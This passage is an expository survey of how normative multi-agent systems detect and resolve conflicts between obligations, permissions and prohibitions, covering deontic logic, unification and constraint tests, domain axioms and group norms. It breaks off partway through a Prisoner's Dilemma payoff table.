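# Detecting and resolving conflicts between norms in multi-agent systems

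## Norms for software agents and what counts as a conflict

A normative multi-agent system is a society of software agents with explicit rules of conduct. Each rule, or norm, obliges, permits or forbids some agent to do something under stated conditions. The system stores its norms as data, so the agents, or the platform they run on, can read them, check behaviour against them and change them. Published examples include share trading, scientific computing and a rescue mission. A normative conflict arises when an agent cannot follow one norm without breaking another. Work on such conflicts borrows heavily from legal theory and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

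A software agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In an open system, different people design the agents for their own ends, so no single team can program good behaviour into all of them. Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, present norms as a way to influence such agents without directly interfering with their autonomy. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, value norms because they offer a guarantee that does not depend on how any agent works inside. If all the agents follow the norms, the designers can promise something about the system as a whole, and each agent can predict what the others will do. But an autonomous agent can break a norm, which is why some systems attach sanctions, and an agent with several roles may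 find that the norms of one role conflict with those of another.

### A research agent and its two contracts

Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2007), in *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, describe an agent that needs some research data analysed. The agent is the project's principal investigator, and its contract with the funder forbids anyone to publish data. A public non-profit organisation will analyse the data for free, but its terms oblige users to publish their input data in a public repository. Once the agent accepts those terms, it must break either the funder's contract by publishing the data or the terms of the service by withholding it.

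In slightly simplified notation, the funder's prohibition looks like this:

⟨F X:Y publish(D), 1, 1, 1000⟩

- F is the modality, a prohibition (F for "forbidden"). The alternatives are O for an obligation and P for a permission.
- X:Y is the addressee, an agent X in a role Y. Capital letters stand for variables, so this norm binds every agent in every role. The same contract's ban on expense claims names one agent in one role.
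- publish(D) is the action, with one parameter, the data D.
- Constraints may follow the action and narrow it. A permission to claim(X) with the constraint X = travel covers travel costs and nothing else.
- The three numbers are times: when the norm enters the system, when it becomes active and when it expires.

The obligation that comes with the free service has the same form, ⟨O A:R publish(D′), 1, 1, 1000⟩. Together, the parts define the norm's scope, which is the agents, actions, parameter values and times it applies to.

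There is no agreed format for norms. Santos and colleagues found norms that apply to whole organisations, norms that regulate a state of affairs rather than an action, and norms that include their own rewards and punishments. Some norms also name a context. In one stock-exchange example, the intermediary in a sale of shares must agree to the terms of the contract upon signature. The context is the USA, and the norm is in force on a single day, from noon until one second before midnight.

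The times affect what counts as a breach. Under the compliance test of Vasconcelos and colleagues, an agent violates an active prohibition as soon as the record of actions includes one that the norm prohibits. It violates an obligation only if the obligation has expired with no matching action on record. So the funder could point to a breach on the day the data appeared, while the non-profit would have to wait until time 1000 to do so. Permissions add no test unless the designers decide that agents may do only what some norm explicitly permits.

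### Why standard deontic logic cannot hold a conflict

Deontic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright established as a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, is the natural source for a theory of O, P and F. Its benchmark system is standard deontic logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents this system with O as basic and defines P and F from it. P(p), "p is permitted", means ¬O(¬p), or that there is no obligation that p be false. F(p), "p is forbidden", means O(¬p).

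One of the axioms, which logicians usually call D, is O(p) → ¬O(¬p). It means that if something is obligatory, its opposite is not. Let p be "the data are published". The free service requires the research agent to publish the data, O(p), and the funder forbids it, F(p), which is O(¬p). By axiom D, O(p) implies ¬O(¬p), which contradicts the funder's O(¬p), so the logic rules out a situation that the agent could actually face.

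Deleting D looks like the obvious repair. It fails, for a reason that Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, lay out:

1. The agent has O(p) and O(¬p).
2. By the principle of aggregation, two obligations add up to an obligation to do both. This gives O(p ∧ ¬p), an obligation to publish and not to publish.
3. In classical logic an impossible statement entails every statement, so p ∧ ¬p entails q, whatever q is.
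4. By the principle of inheritance, whatever follows from something obligatory is itself obligatory. So O(q).

If q is "the agent deletes every file it can reach", the agent now has a duty to do that. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. In the usual semantics, O(p) is true when p holds in every acceptable world, meaning every possible world in which all the obligations are met. Axiom D amounts to assuming that at least one such world exists. When two obligations clash, no world is acceptable, so every statement trivially holds in all acceptable worlds and therefore counts as obligatory.

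The definitions also reverse the relative seriousness of conflicts. A permission and a prohibition on the same thing, P(p) and F(p), are defined as ¬O(¬p) and O(¬p), which contradict each other even without D. Yet an agent can easily avoid this conflict by not using the permission.

Even sensible rules written by one person can conflict when an agent breaks one of them. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (Braga, Haeulser and Santos, 2017) gives the example of a protocol in which one agent announces a task and others bid for it. Every agent must bid. If they all bid, someone must get the task. If they do not all bid, a fallback rule applies and nobody may get it. When one agent fails to bid, standard deontic logic still derives from the duty to bid that someone must get the task, but it also derives from the fallback rule that nobody may. This situation will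 arise often in a society of autonomous agents.

Logicians can stop the explosion by weakening aggregation, weakening inheritance, or adopting a logic in which a contradiction does not entail everything, but each repair also blocks inferences we want to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has promised one friend to meet him and another friend not to. The same person must also visit Tom and must, if he visits Tom, hand over a letter. The letter has nothing to do with the clashing promises, but none of the three repairs lets us infer the duty to hand it over.

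Lou Goble's version allows inheritance only where the obligation is explicitly stated to be free of conflict. Strasser and colleagues object that the user then has to add those assurances by hand, and that one mistaken assurance brings the explosion back. Their own logics treat obligations as free of conflict unless the premises force a conflict, and give the same conclusions as the standard system whenever the premises are consistent. More recently, *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) defines a calculus that represents conflicts as attacks between arguments. A logic can therefore keep its other conclusions intact despite a conflict, but the research agent still has to decide whether to publish.

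A further objection is that a logic of truth may not apply to norms. One can follow, ignore or repeal the norm "Publish your data", but it is neither true nor false. Braga and colleagues take this view, as do some logicians, who treat norms as basic items from which a set of rules generates obligations.

System builders therefore had good reason to treat norms as data for a program to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues keep all the norms in force in one collection, the "global normative state", and a logic program compares the entries by unification, which means finding values for their variables that make two expressions identical. Two conflicting entries in the collection are not a logical contradiction, so the program can find them, report them and keep running. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) takes a related approach to legal norms. It distinguishes contradictions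 from conflicts and represents irresolvable conflicts explicitly in a machine-readable ontology.

The norms of Vasconcelos and colleagues govern only single actions, which limits what they can express. They cannot express a rule against permitting others to smoke in the building, for example.

### Kinds of conflict

The most important difference between conflicts, for an agent, is whether it can comply with all the norms involved. It cannot do so when one norm requires an action that another prohibits. If the action is only permitted, the agent can comply by not taking it. For example, the funder's contract forbids all expense claims and then permits claims for staff costs and travel, so an agent could comply with all of those norms by claiming nothing. Two obligations can also conflict if the agent cannot perform both actions at once.

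Papers differ in what they call a "conflict". According to Santos and colleagues, Elhag, Breuker and Brouwer (2000) use the term only for a clash between an obligation and a prohibition, and call a clash between a permission and a prohibition an "inconsistency". Kollingbaum and colleagues call both conflicts. The broader usage is convenient, though a clash between a permission and a prohibition is the weaker of the two.

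A weaker conflict can still do harm. Under the traditional legal test, two norms conflict only if one person cannot comply with both. Hill (1987), in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, rejects this test as too narrow and holds that norms conflict when one interferes with the purpose of another. In Gibbons v. Ogden, a US Supreme Court case of 1824, Congress had licensed Gibbons to run steamboats in the coasting trade, and New York had granted Ogden a monopoly in its waters. Gibbons could have obeyed both laws by staying in port, but his licence would then have been worthless, and the court held that the state law had to give way. Hill's point is sound but hard to apply in software, because a norm in the format above has no field for its purpose. A program can detect that a permission and a prohibition overlap, but not whether the overlap defeats the purpose of either.

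Hill divides conflicts into three species:

- A contradiction fails the traditional test. In 1840 the sheriff of Middlesex had orders from one authority to hand the proceeds of a sale to a creditor and orders from another to withhold them.
- A collision involves at least one permission or legal power, as in the steamboat case. It is always avoidable, because nobody has to use a permission or a power.
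- A competition sets the laws of two jurisdictions against each other. Virginia had abolished the rule that stops spouses from suing one another, but its own choice-of-law rule required its courts to apply the law of the place of the accident, and Kentucky still had the old rule.

By this scheme the research agent faces a contradiction. It also shares something with competition, since nothing in the example puts anyone above both the funder and the non-profit. (The sheriff had two masters as well, so the boundary is not sharp.)

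Conflicts can also be classified by whether detecting them requires knowledge of the domain. A direct conflict is visible from the norms alone, as when one norm obliges an agent to publish and another forbids it. Detecting an indirect conflict also requires some fact about the domain. For example, an agent that must do q and must not do p cannot comply with both norms if doing q involves doing p.

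The research agent meets one of these if it tries to escape by turning to a commercial firm, which offers the same analysis for a fee and imposes no duty to publish. The obligation to pay conflicts with the contract only when we add that paying for something eventually means claiming it as an expense, because fees are not on the list of permitted claims. Vasconcelos and colleagues concede that such links between actions can be hard to establish in real life.

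The fact that creates the conflict may also be temporary. Hill cites a Liverpool bus driver who has a duty to drive carefully and a duty to keep to the timetable. In Hill's invented figures, the timetable allows 70 minutes for a route that nobody can drive safely in 75. On an empty road, the driver might be able to fulfil both duties.

The legal theorist Alf Ross classified conflicts between norms by how far their scopes overlap. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) applies his scheme to agents, using the example of a sister in the kitchen. "Help me cook" and "do not help me cook" are in total-total conflict because they cover the same behaviour. "Do not help me cook" and "help me cook these vegetables" are in total-partial conflict because the scope of the second lies inside that of the first. In an intersecting conflict, each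 norm also covers cases that the other does not, as when one forbids publishing patient data and another requires publishing everything collected last year. Confusingly, the paper calls total-total conflicts "direct" and total-partial conflicts "indirect", although the distinction does not depend on facts about the domain.

Described in ordinary language, the research agent's conflict is total-partial, because the agent is forbidden to publish anything but required to publish the data it sends for analysis. However, Kollingbaum and colleagues write the duty with an unrestricted variable, so the two norms overlap completely in their notation.

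Two norms can overlap without conflicting. Olson and colleagues consider someone who must cook on Monday and may choose whether to help cook that morning. The second norm falls within the first, but the two don't conflict because the person can meet the obligation by cooking alone. The research agent has no such alternative, because the service requires publication of the same data it analyses.

### Four ways out

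The literature describes four ways to resolve such a conflict. The agent can rank the norms and follow the highest-ranked one, as lawyers do when they give priority to the norm that comes from a higher authority, is more recent or is more specific. Someone can rewrite a norm so that the two scopes no longer overlap, for instance by exempting data sent to the free service from the ban. The parties can agree on a change, which here means asking the funder or the non-profit for different terms. Or both norms can stay as they are, and the agent chooses which one to break and faces the consequences.

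## Detecting a conflict by comparing two norms

A program can search a collection of norms for conflicts by taking them two at a time and checking whether some action falls under both. Vasconcelos and colleagues developed a test of this kind in a series of papers. The earliest, *Resolving conflict and inconsistency in norm-regulated virtual organizations* (2007), used unification alone, and its successors added constraints such as ranges of numbers. In the version with constraints, a prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if three conditions hold:

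1. The agents, roles and actions in the two norms unify.
2. At least one set of values satisfies the constraints of both norms.
3. The periods in which the norms are active overlap.

The research agent's two norms meet all three conditions. Both apply to any agent in any role, publish(D) matches publish(D′), neither norm has constraints, and both are active from time 1 to time 1000.

### Matching the actions

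Unification is a form of pattern matching in which both patterns may contain variables. Two actions can unify only if they have the same name and the same number of parameters. The program then compares the parameters position by position. Two constants match only if they are identical, while a variable matches anything as long as it keeps the same value throughout.

Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments* (2007), give an example about sharing information. One norm forbids everyone to share any information with agent ag1, written share(Info, ag1). Another obliges everyone to share one particular item with all other agents, written share(info1, X). If Info is info1 and X is ag1, both actions become share(info1, ag1). The program records these replacements as the substitution {Info/info1, X/ag1}, which shows that the norms conflict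 only over sharing info1 with ag1. If the prohibition had named info2 instead, no substitution would make the two actions identical, and the program would report no conflict.

### The sensor example

The constraints come into play once the actions match. The standard example in these papers concerns a sensor, s1, that agents can deploy at a position (X, Y) on a grid. One norm obliges them to deploy it in a certain area and another forbids them to deploy it in an area that partly coincides:

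- O A₁:R₁ deploy(s1, X₁, Y₁), where 10 ≤ X₁ ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ Y₁ ≤ 45
- F A₂:R₂ deploy(s1, X₂, Y₂), where 5 ≤ X₂ ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y₂ ≤ 40

Both norms refer to the same sensor and their variables can be matched, so unification succeeds. X₁ and X₂ now stand for a single number that must satisfy the limits in both norms, and the same is true of Y₁ and Y₂.

| | Obligation | Prohibition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
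| X | 10 to 50 | 5 to 60 | 10 to 50 |
| Y | 5 to 45 | 15 to 40 | 15 to 40 |

The norms therefore conflict wherever X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40. (Vasconcelos and colleagues print the upper bound of X as 60, and Santos and colleagues repeat the figure, but it is a slip. At X = 55 the prohibition applies and the obligation does not.)

A program can detect the conflict without working out this rectangle. It passes the combined constraints to an off-the-shelf solver, such as the one supplied with the programming language SICStus Prolog, which only has to establish that a solution exists. If the prohibition had started at X = 51, there would be no solution and no conflict. The solver requires all the constraints on a norm to hold, so a designer has to write two norms to cover "X below 10 or X equal to 15".

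The time check is simpler. One norm must become active between the other's activation and expiry, inclusive. A prohibition that starts after the obligation has expired does not conflict with it, even if their areas overlap.

### When an overlap is not a conflict

If the agent in the sensor example only has to deploy the sensor once, it can comply with both norms by choosing position (20, 10), which satisfies the obligation and lies outside the prohibited area. On a grid of whole numbers, the obligation covers 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions. The prohibition rules out 41 × 26 = 1,066 of them, which leaves 615.

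The test reports a conflict anyway because it treats every variable as meaning "for all values". This is natural for a prohibition, because a ban on deploying the sensor in an area covers every position in it. But an obligation usually calls for one action with one of the possible values, as Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their method's limits. Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves read obligations this way in their compliance test, where a single matching action fulfils an obligation. So an agent that deploys the sensor at (20, 10) complies with both norms, even though the conflict test implies that no agent can.

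False alarms like this one matter because the same papers then resolve each conflict by narrowing one of the norms. Their example narrows the prohibition so that it no longer covers 1,066 positions where somebody wanted no sensor, even though the agent could have used one of the other 615.

### Indirect conflicts and domain axioms

Unification alone cannot show that paying for a service leads to an expense claim, because "pay" and "claim" are different names. The designer has to supply the connection as a domain axiom, a rule that rewrites one action as one or more others. For the research agent, the axiom is pay(X) → claim(X).

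In Kollingbaum and colleagues' example, the commercial firm's terms oblige the agent to pay(fee). The program finds no match for this in the funder's contract, so it applies the axiom to rewrite the obligation as one to claim(fee). The ordinary test then detects a direct conflict between the rewritten obligation and the funder's ban on claims.

An axiom can also break an action into several. In the rescue scenario of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the commander of team A must evacuate aid workers from position (40, 50), but bad weather has led to a ban on flying helicopters. A domain axiom rewrites an evacuation as three actions: gathering intelligence on the area, flying a helicopter there and lifting the people out.

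The program passes the obligation to evacuate on to each of these actions. One of the resulting norms obliges the commander to fly a helicopter to (40, 50), which conflicts with the ban. If none of the resulting norms had conflicted, the program would have searched for axioms that apply to the new actions and continued down the chain.

This procedure rewrites only one norm of the pair, so a program should run it in both orders. Kollingbaum and colleagues note that when agents can also delegate norms to one another, the definition needs a check for loops. Carelessly written axioms also make this check necessary, because a program given both p → q and q → p could loop forever.

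A more serious problem is that the procedure extends a prohibition on an action to each of the action's parts. This is correct for obligations, but an agent forbidden to do the whole action may still do some of its parts. Suppose the commander must not evacuate the workers but must gather intelligence about the area. The program bans each part of the evacuation, including intelligence gathering, and so reports a conflict. But the commander can comply with both norms by gathering the intelligence and leaving the helicopters on the carrier.

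### Four relations between actions

Part of the trouble is that the arrow in a domain axiom stands for too many things. Vasconcelos and colleagues use it for the parts of an action, its side effects and its causal effects, and deliberately do not distinguish between them. Santos and colleagues describe a Java program by da Silva and Zahn, the Conflict Checker, that takes a more discriminating approach. Its first version recognised refinement and composition, and an extension added mutual exclusion (which its developers call orthogonality) and dependency. In a rescue mission, these relations could give rise to the following conflicts:

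| Relation | Example | Norms that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement: one action is a special kind of another | Flying is a kind of travelling | Must fly; must not travel |
| Composition: one action is part of another | An evacuation includes lifting people out | Must evacuate; must not lift anyone out |
| Mutual exclusion: an agent cannot do both at once | A pilot cannot fly to two places at the same time | Must fly to the workers now; must fly to the carrier now |
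| Dependency: one action is a precondition of another | The pilot needs intelligence before flying | Must fly; must not gather intelligence |

The direction of a relation matters. An agent that must travel but must not fly can go by road. In an example from Vasconcelos and colleagues, permission to move conflicts with a ban on flying, but they assume that flying is the only way to move.

Mutual exclusion can detect a conflict between two obligations, which the three-part test cannot do because it requires one of the norms to be a prohibition. Santos and colleagues also report a related method, by Günay and Yolum, for norms that apply only under certain conditions. It finds a conflict when the conditions can hold together but the required outcomes cannot. For example, a member of a conference's programme committee must review any paper that the chair assigns, and must not review a paper by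 a colleague. These norms conflict because the chair may assign a colleague's paper, and the member cannot both review it and not review it. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave conditional norms for later work, so their ban on flying does not specify the weather in which it applies. Something outside the norm has to put the ban in place when the weather turns bad.

### Checking the side effects of plans

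Another way to find indirect conflicts is to look at what the agent would do. *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) presents a design for agents whose obligations give them reasons to act, and applies it to automated business transactions. A NoA agent chooses from ready-made plans, and the designer attaches a list of effects to each plan.

These lists help detect a conflict when one norm concerns an action and the other concerns a state of affairs. Suppose one norm requires an agent to move toy block a from block b to block c, and another forbids it to bring about a state in which a is on c. The norms have no action in common, but the plan for moving the block lists "a is on c" among its effects.

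Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues, in *Norm Refinement* (2006), define a plan p as consistent with the agent's norms if it passes three checks:

- p ∉ T_F: the plan is not itself a forbidden action.
- S_F ∩ effects(p) = ∅: none of its effects is a forbidden state.
- S_O ∩ neg_effects(p) = ∅: it does not undo any state that the agent has an obligation to achieve.

The agent then gathers all the plans that would fulfil a given obligation. It labels the obligation strongly consistent if all of these plans are consistent, weakly consistent if at least one is, and inconsistent if none is.

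In their example, the action shift(X, Y, Z) moves block X from the top of Y to the top of Z. Each variable has two possible values (a or b for X, r or s for Y, u or v for Z), so there are eight possible moves, and a prohibition on moving block a rules out four. An obligation to move a from r can be met in two ways, one for each destination. Both are forbidden, so the obligation is inconsistent. If any of the eight moves would fulfil the obligation, it would be weakly consistent, because four moves would still be permitted. If the prohibition covered only moving a from s, the obligation to move a from r would be strongly consistent.

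These labels deal with the false alarm in the sensor example. The obligation to deploy the sensor is weakly consistent because 615 of its 1,681 options are open, so the agent only has to choose its position carefully. The research agent's obligation to report on the experiment is inconsistent, because the report requires data analysis and both available services would make the agent break the funder's contract. If the funder agreed to cover the fee, one service would no longer break the contract, and the obligation would become weakly consistent.

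Under these definitions, an obligation counts as both strongly consistent and inconsistent if the agent has no plan for it, because it is then trivially true that all of the agent's options are consistent and that none of them is. A program has to check for this case separately.

The labels inform a NoA agent's choice, but the agent still considers inconsistent options and may decide to break a norm.

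In *Normative rational agents*, Tufiş and Ganascia restate the labels as logical formulas and also apply them to the agent's intentions, the goals it has already committed to. An obligation may be compatible with every other norm and still require a plan that would undo something the agent is trying to achieve. They also treat a permission as an exception to a prohibition, so an effect that one norm forbids and another permits does not count against a plan. The test of Vasconcelos and colleagues would instead report a conflict between the two norms.

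### What the test guarantees

Vasconcelos and colleagues assume a unification algorithm that always terminates, gives correct answers and runs in linear time (proportional to the size of the expressions), but they do not supply one. Santos and colleagues reviewed a sister paper by Vasconcelos and Norman that makes the same claims, and say they could not confirm the claims without the algorithm. The assumption seems fair, since unification is a standard operation in automated theorem proving and has many published algorithms.

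It covers only one step of the test, however. The time the constraint check takes depends on the solver and on the constraints the designer writes. Ranges like those in the sensor example are easy to check, but the norm format also allows arithmetic functions, and no algorithm can settle every case if designers freely multiply whole-number variables. The number of comparisons also grows with the number of norms. Checking a collection of 1,000 norms from scratch means comparing 499,500 pairs, although adding one norm to a conflict-free collection of that size takes only 1,000 comparisons at first.

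All the detection methods that Santos and colleagues surveyed compare two norms at a time. Some conflicts involve three or more norms, so even a correct result from these methods applies only to pairs.

### What the test presupposes

The people who write the norms have to share a vocabulary. If the funder forbids publish(D) and the non-profit requires release(D), the program misses the conflict because the actions do not unify. It also misses the conflict if both use "publish" but only one includes a second parameter for the repository. The program may also report a conflict that does not exist if "claim" means claiming expenses in one contract and claiming authorship in another.

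Designers can connect different vocabularies through an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and the relations between them. Santos and colleagues report that Şensoy and colleagues did this with a system called OWL-POLAR, which looks for a conflict between two norms by checking whether an ontology is consistent. The check can use any relations between concepts that the ontology contains. But in the ontology language OWL-POLAR uses, the check is NEXPTIME-complete in the worst case, so a hard case can take impractically long. The simpler test needs less computation partly because it leaves people to work out how the concepts are related.

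Someone also has to write down the relations between actions. Vasconcelos and colleagues take a set of domain axioms as given, but preparing them requires getting the knowledge from experts. With NoA, designers instead have to list the effects of every plan. In both cases an omission is hard to notice. If nobody has written pay(X) → claim(X), the program approves the commercial service, and the research agent finds out about the conflict when the funder rejects its claim.

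### Why designers accept the price

Norms that are not stated explicitly have to be built into the agents' code. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that engineers can easily change explicit norms and verify that these norms have the desired properties. A ban on publishing that exists only as a few lines in one agent's program is much harder to compare with another organisation's terms of service.

Another is that designers of open systems cannot foresee every conflict. The research agent's conflict arises when it accepts a second contract, long after the designer has finished. Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that an agent will avoid conflicts, even in simple scenarios, so it makes more sense to equip the agent to recognise them than to anticipate every exceptional situation.

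That argument is good but incomplete, because the designer still has to anticipate how actions are related. The approach is worthwhile because these relations can be reused. Once someone has recorded as an axiom that paying leads to claiming, the program can apply it to every later contract that involves a payment. The approach works best where many contracts use a small, stable set of actions, as in trading or scientific computing, and worst where each new contract brings new kinds of action.

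The test's output can also help people make decisions. In the rescue mission, the commander can either fly in bad weather or ask for help from team B, which has troops and helicopters on land nearby. But team B needs intelligence about the area, and team A is forbidden to share what its drones have seen. When the commander considers permitting the release of information about (40, 50) to team B's contact, ag2, the program reports a conflict with the ban on sharing. Each option breaks a rule, and the substitutions identify the flight and the piece of information involved. The commander can then decide whether to risk the helicopters or share the intelligence.

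## Conflicts between the obligations of groups and of their members

To find a conflict between two norms, a program must establish that both apply to the same agent. Organisations seldom name agents in their rules. A university makes rules for its institutes, an institute makes rules for its professors, and a professor named John may have his own terms. The names "university" and "John" do not unify, so a program that compares the norms as written misses any conflict between them.

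### From the university down to John

The Conflict Checker, the Java program that recognises relations between actions, also recognises relations between the entities that norms address. Zahn and da Silva, in *On the Checking of Indirect Normative Conflicts*, describe the program, and da Silva, Braga and Zahn, in *Indirect Normative Conflict*, present a successor called OnCheckIn. The two use five relations between them:

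| Relation | What it connects | How norms travel |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabit | An agent or organisation and its environment | A norm for the environment applies to everyone in it |
| Hierarchy | An organisation and a larger one it belongs to | A norm for the larger organisation applies to the smaller |
| Ownership | A role and the organisation that defines it | A norm for the organisation applies to its roles |
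| Play | An agent and a role | A norm for the role applies to every agent who holds it |
| Play-in | An agent and the organisation where it holds a role | A norm for the organisation applies to the agent |

Santos and colleagues trace a permission to issue a call for papers through a university domain, in which "University" is the environment and UFF, a Brazilian university, is an organisation within it.

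1. UFF inhabits the environment, so UFF may issue a call for papers.
2. The Computing Institute is part of UFF, so the institute may issue one.
3. Professor is a role in the institute, so professors may issue one.
4. John is a professor there, so John may issue one.

Suppose the institute has also told John, by name, not to issue calls for papers. The trace turns the university's permission to issue them into a permission for John, which conflicts with his prohibition, so the program reports a conflict. This is the weaker kind of conflict, since John can comply by issuing nothing. If calls for papers were required rather than permitted, John would break a rule whatever he did.

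The formal rules of da Silva and colleagues do not quite produce this chain. Each norm has a context, which is the environment or organisation where it holds. The inhabit rule passes the norm to UFF but leaves "University" as its context. The hierarchy rule works only on norms whose context is an organisation, so the rules, applied literally, stop at UFF. To complete the chain, each step would also have to move the context down a level.

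Their main example has a similar gap. One norm obliges attendees to keep silent during talks, and another permits students to ask questions during classes. These norms conflict if students are attendees, classes are talks and nobody can ask a question silently. Neither norm is a prohibition, so the three-part test would never compare them. But OnCheckIn, as defined, has no relation between a role and a more general role, so it cannot infer that a student is an attendee. They leave this relation for later and expect it to be easy to add.

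OnCheckIn writes out all the inherited norms before comparing any of them. The Conflict Checker instead looks up the relations again for each pair of norms, which takes less memory but more time.

Da Silva and colleagues also prove that propagation neither adds nor removes regulation. The proof is short because they define the entities that a norm regulates using the same relations that propagation follows. The proof therefore depends on the assumption that a norm for an organisation is a norm for everyone in it. The call for papers example gives a reason to doubt this, since a university that may issue a call probably wants a single call rather than one from every professor.

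### One agent with two roles

An organisation can give an agent conflicting obligations by assigning it two roles, even if the norms of each role are consistent. Santos and colleagues describe a logic by Cholvy and Cuppens (1995) in which conflicts arise only when an agent holds more than one role. Each role has a conflict-free set of norms, and an agent takes on the norms of every role it holds. In their example, a Christian ought not to kill his neighbour, and a soldier who has orders to kill an enemy ought to kill him. A Christian soldier with such orders has conflicting obligations if the enemy counts as his neighbour.

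Günay and Yolum describe a milder version of the same problem, in which a reviewer must review every paper the chair assigns but must not review a colleague's paper. The duty comes with membership of the programme committee, while the ban applies because the reviewer also has colleagues at work. The two norms conflict only when the chair assigns a colleague's paper. A program can warn of this conflict by examining the reviewer's norms, but it is the chair who can avoid it, by giving such papers to other reviewers.

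### Passing a norm to another agent

Delegation can create a conflict for an agent that was not a party to the original contract. Kollingbaum and colleagues represent it with the same kind of domain axiom that links paying to claiming, except that the arrow also states which agent and role hand over the action and which take it on. Their research agent must report on an experiment, and the axioms extend this obligation step by step:

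1. Reporting on the experiment requires doing the experiment.
2. Doing the experiment requires sending the data to a subcontractor.
3. When the agent sends the data, the subcontractor must receive it.
4. Once the subcontractor has received the data, it must analyse it and send back the results.

The obligation passes to the subcontractor at step 3. Suppose the experiment produced medical data, which the subcontractor's own rules forbid it to analyse. The research agent's duty to report then conflicts with a rule in another organisation, although the agent's contract contains nothing about that rule. A program that checks only the research agent's norms would miss the conflict and approve the plan.

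Delegation does not help the research agent with its original problem either. The funder's ban on publishing applies, as written, to any agent in any role, so the agent cannot comply by having another agent publish the data. The notation does not address the legal question of whether a contract can bind people who never signed it.

The axioms transfer the norm along with the action but do not specify who is responsible for a failure. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, give the example of a removal company contracted to move the contents of a house, including a piano. The company cannot move pianos, so it hires a subcontractor. The subcontractor must then move the piano, but the company remains responsible to the customer.

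### Norms for each member and norms for the group

Aldewereld and colleagues separate three sets of agents that most norm formats treat as one. The addressees are those to whom the norm applies, the actors are those who must do something (or refrain from it), and the "responsibles" are those who take the blame if the norm fails. The law on school attendance addresses children, who are also the actors, but their parents are responsible. The paper combines three ways of acting with three ways of assigning blame, and illustrates each combination:

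| | Blame falls on individuals | Blame falls on a representative | Blame falls on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member acts | Committee members must return their reviews on time | Employees do a task, and management answers for it | Every child cleans a table, or the class misses its break |
| A representative acts | The group leader submits a report, or each student fails | The secretary takes minutes, and the chair answers for them | The child who broke the flowerpot confesses, or the class misses its break |
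| The members act together | No more than three children may enter the shop together | PhD students pack their supervisor's things, and the supervisor answers for it | The class cleans the room together, or it misses its break |

Propagation is right only for the top row, where each member has to act. In another of the paper's examples, the members of a project team must file a report within 48 hours of a meeting, and one report is enough for the whole team to comply. Propagation would give every member a duty to file one. If another norm forbade one member to write reports, the program would flag a conflict, even though a colleague could resolve it by writing the report.

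So the effect of a ban on one member depends on the kind of group norm:

- If each member must act, the banned member has a conflict and the others do not.
- If one member's action is enough, there is a conflict only when bans cover everyone who could act.
- If the members must act together, a ban on anyone they need makes the whole group fail.

An agent can also take the blame when its own norms don't conflict. In the example of the minutes, every meeting must have public minutes, and the chair is responsible for making sure the secretary takes them correctly. If a confidentiality rule forbids the secretary to record what people say, the chair will take the blame, although no rule forbids the chair to do anything. A program has to connect the chair's responsibility with the secretary's action to find this conflict.

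The shop rule, which lets no more than three children enter together, causes a different problem when four children each have an errand that obliges them to enter at noon. Any four of these five norms can be satisfied together, but all five cannot, so comparing norms in pairs will not reveal the conflict. Propagating the ban would make matters worse, because it would forbid each child to enter at all.

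Aldewereld and colleagues define groups as sets with optional limits on their size, so they can at least write the shop rule as a single norm. Without such limits, a designer would have to list more than a million groups of four or more children for a class of 20. The definitions also still apply when children join or leave the class.

Assigning blame within a group requires knowing what each member was supposed to do. Aldewereld and colleagues build on work by Grossi, Dignum, Royakkers and Meyer (2004), who connect a collective obligation to individual ones through the group's plan and its allocation of tasks. When the class has to clean its room and the plan gives Tom the windows, he is to blame if they are dirty. If nobody was assigned the windows, dirty windows show that the class has failed but not who is to blame. Aldewereld and colleagues object that this work covers only obligations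 and collective action, which leaves out bans like the one on entering the shop.

Even a clear allocation of obligations does not settle who deserves blame. Tamminga and Hindriks point out that an agent who fails to fulfil an obligation may have a justification or an excuse. A conflict with another norm may well provide one. For example, if Tom's doctor has forbidden him to climb ladders, the fault may lie with whoever assigned him the windows.

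Allocating a group's obligation to its members can conflict with the group's other rules. For example, some computer science departments exempt senior academics from teaching. If only the senior academics in such a department know a subject, the department could have a duty to teach it but nobody it may assign to do so.

### Obligations in a group's interest

*Moral conflicts between groups of agents* (Kooi and Tamminga, 2008) starts from the options open to groups and whose interest each outcome serves, whereas all the methods above start from written norms. Its logic deals with sentences of the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that φ", where φ is some state of affairs. F and G may be the same group, different groups or single agents. Kooi and Tamminga introduced the approach in *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic* (2006), which extends a logic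 by the philosopher John Horty.

Each agent in the model has a set of options, and a group's options are the combinations of its members' options. Every outcome has a utility for each agent, and a group's utility is the average of its members' utilities. One option of a group G dominates another for a group F if it is at least as good for F whatever the agents outside G do, and better in at least one case. When the number of options is finite, G ought to ensure φ if every option of G that is undominated for F guarantees φ.

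The Prisoner's Dilemma, which Kooi and Tamminga use as their illustration, shows how the two groups matter. Two prisoners must each stay silent or confess. With the following illustrative payoffs, higher numbers are better, and the average is the utility of the pair:

| | Prisoner 2 stays silent | Prisoner 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner 1 stays silent | 2 and 2 (average 2) | 0 and 3 (average 1.5) |
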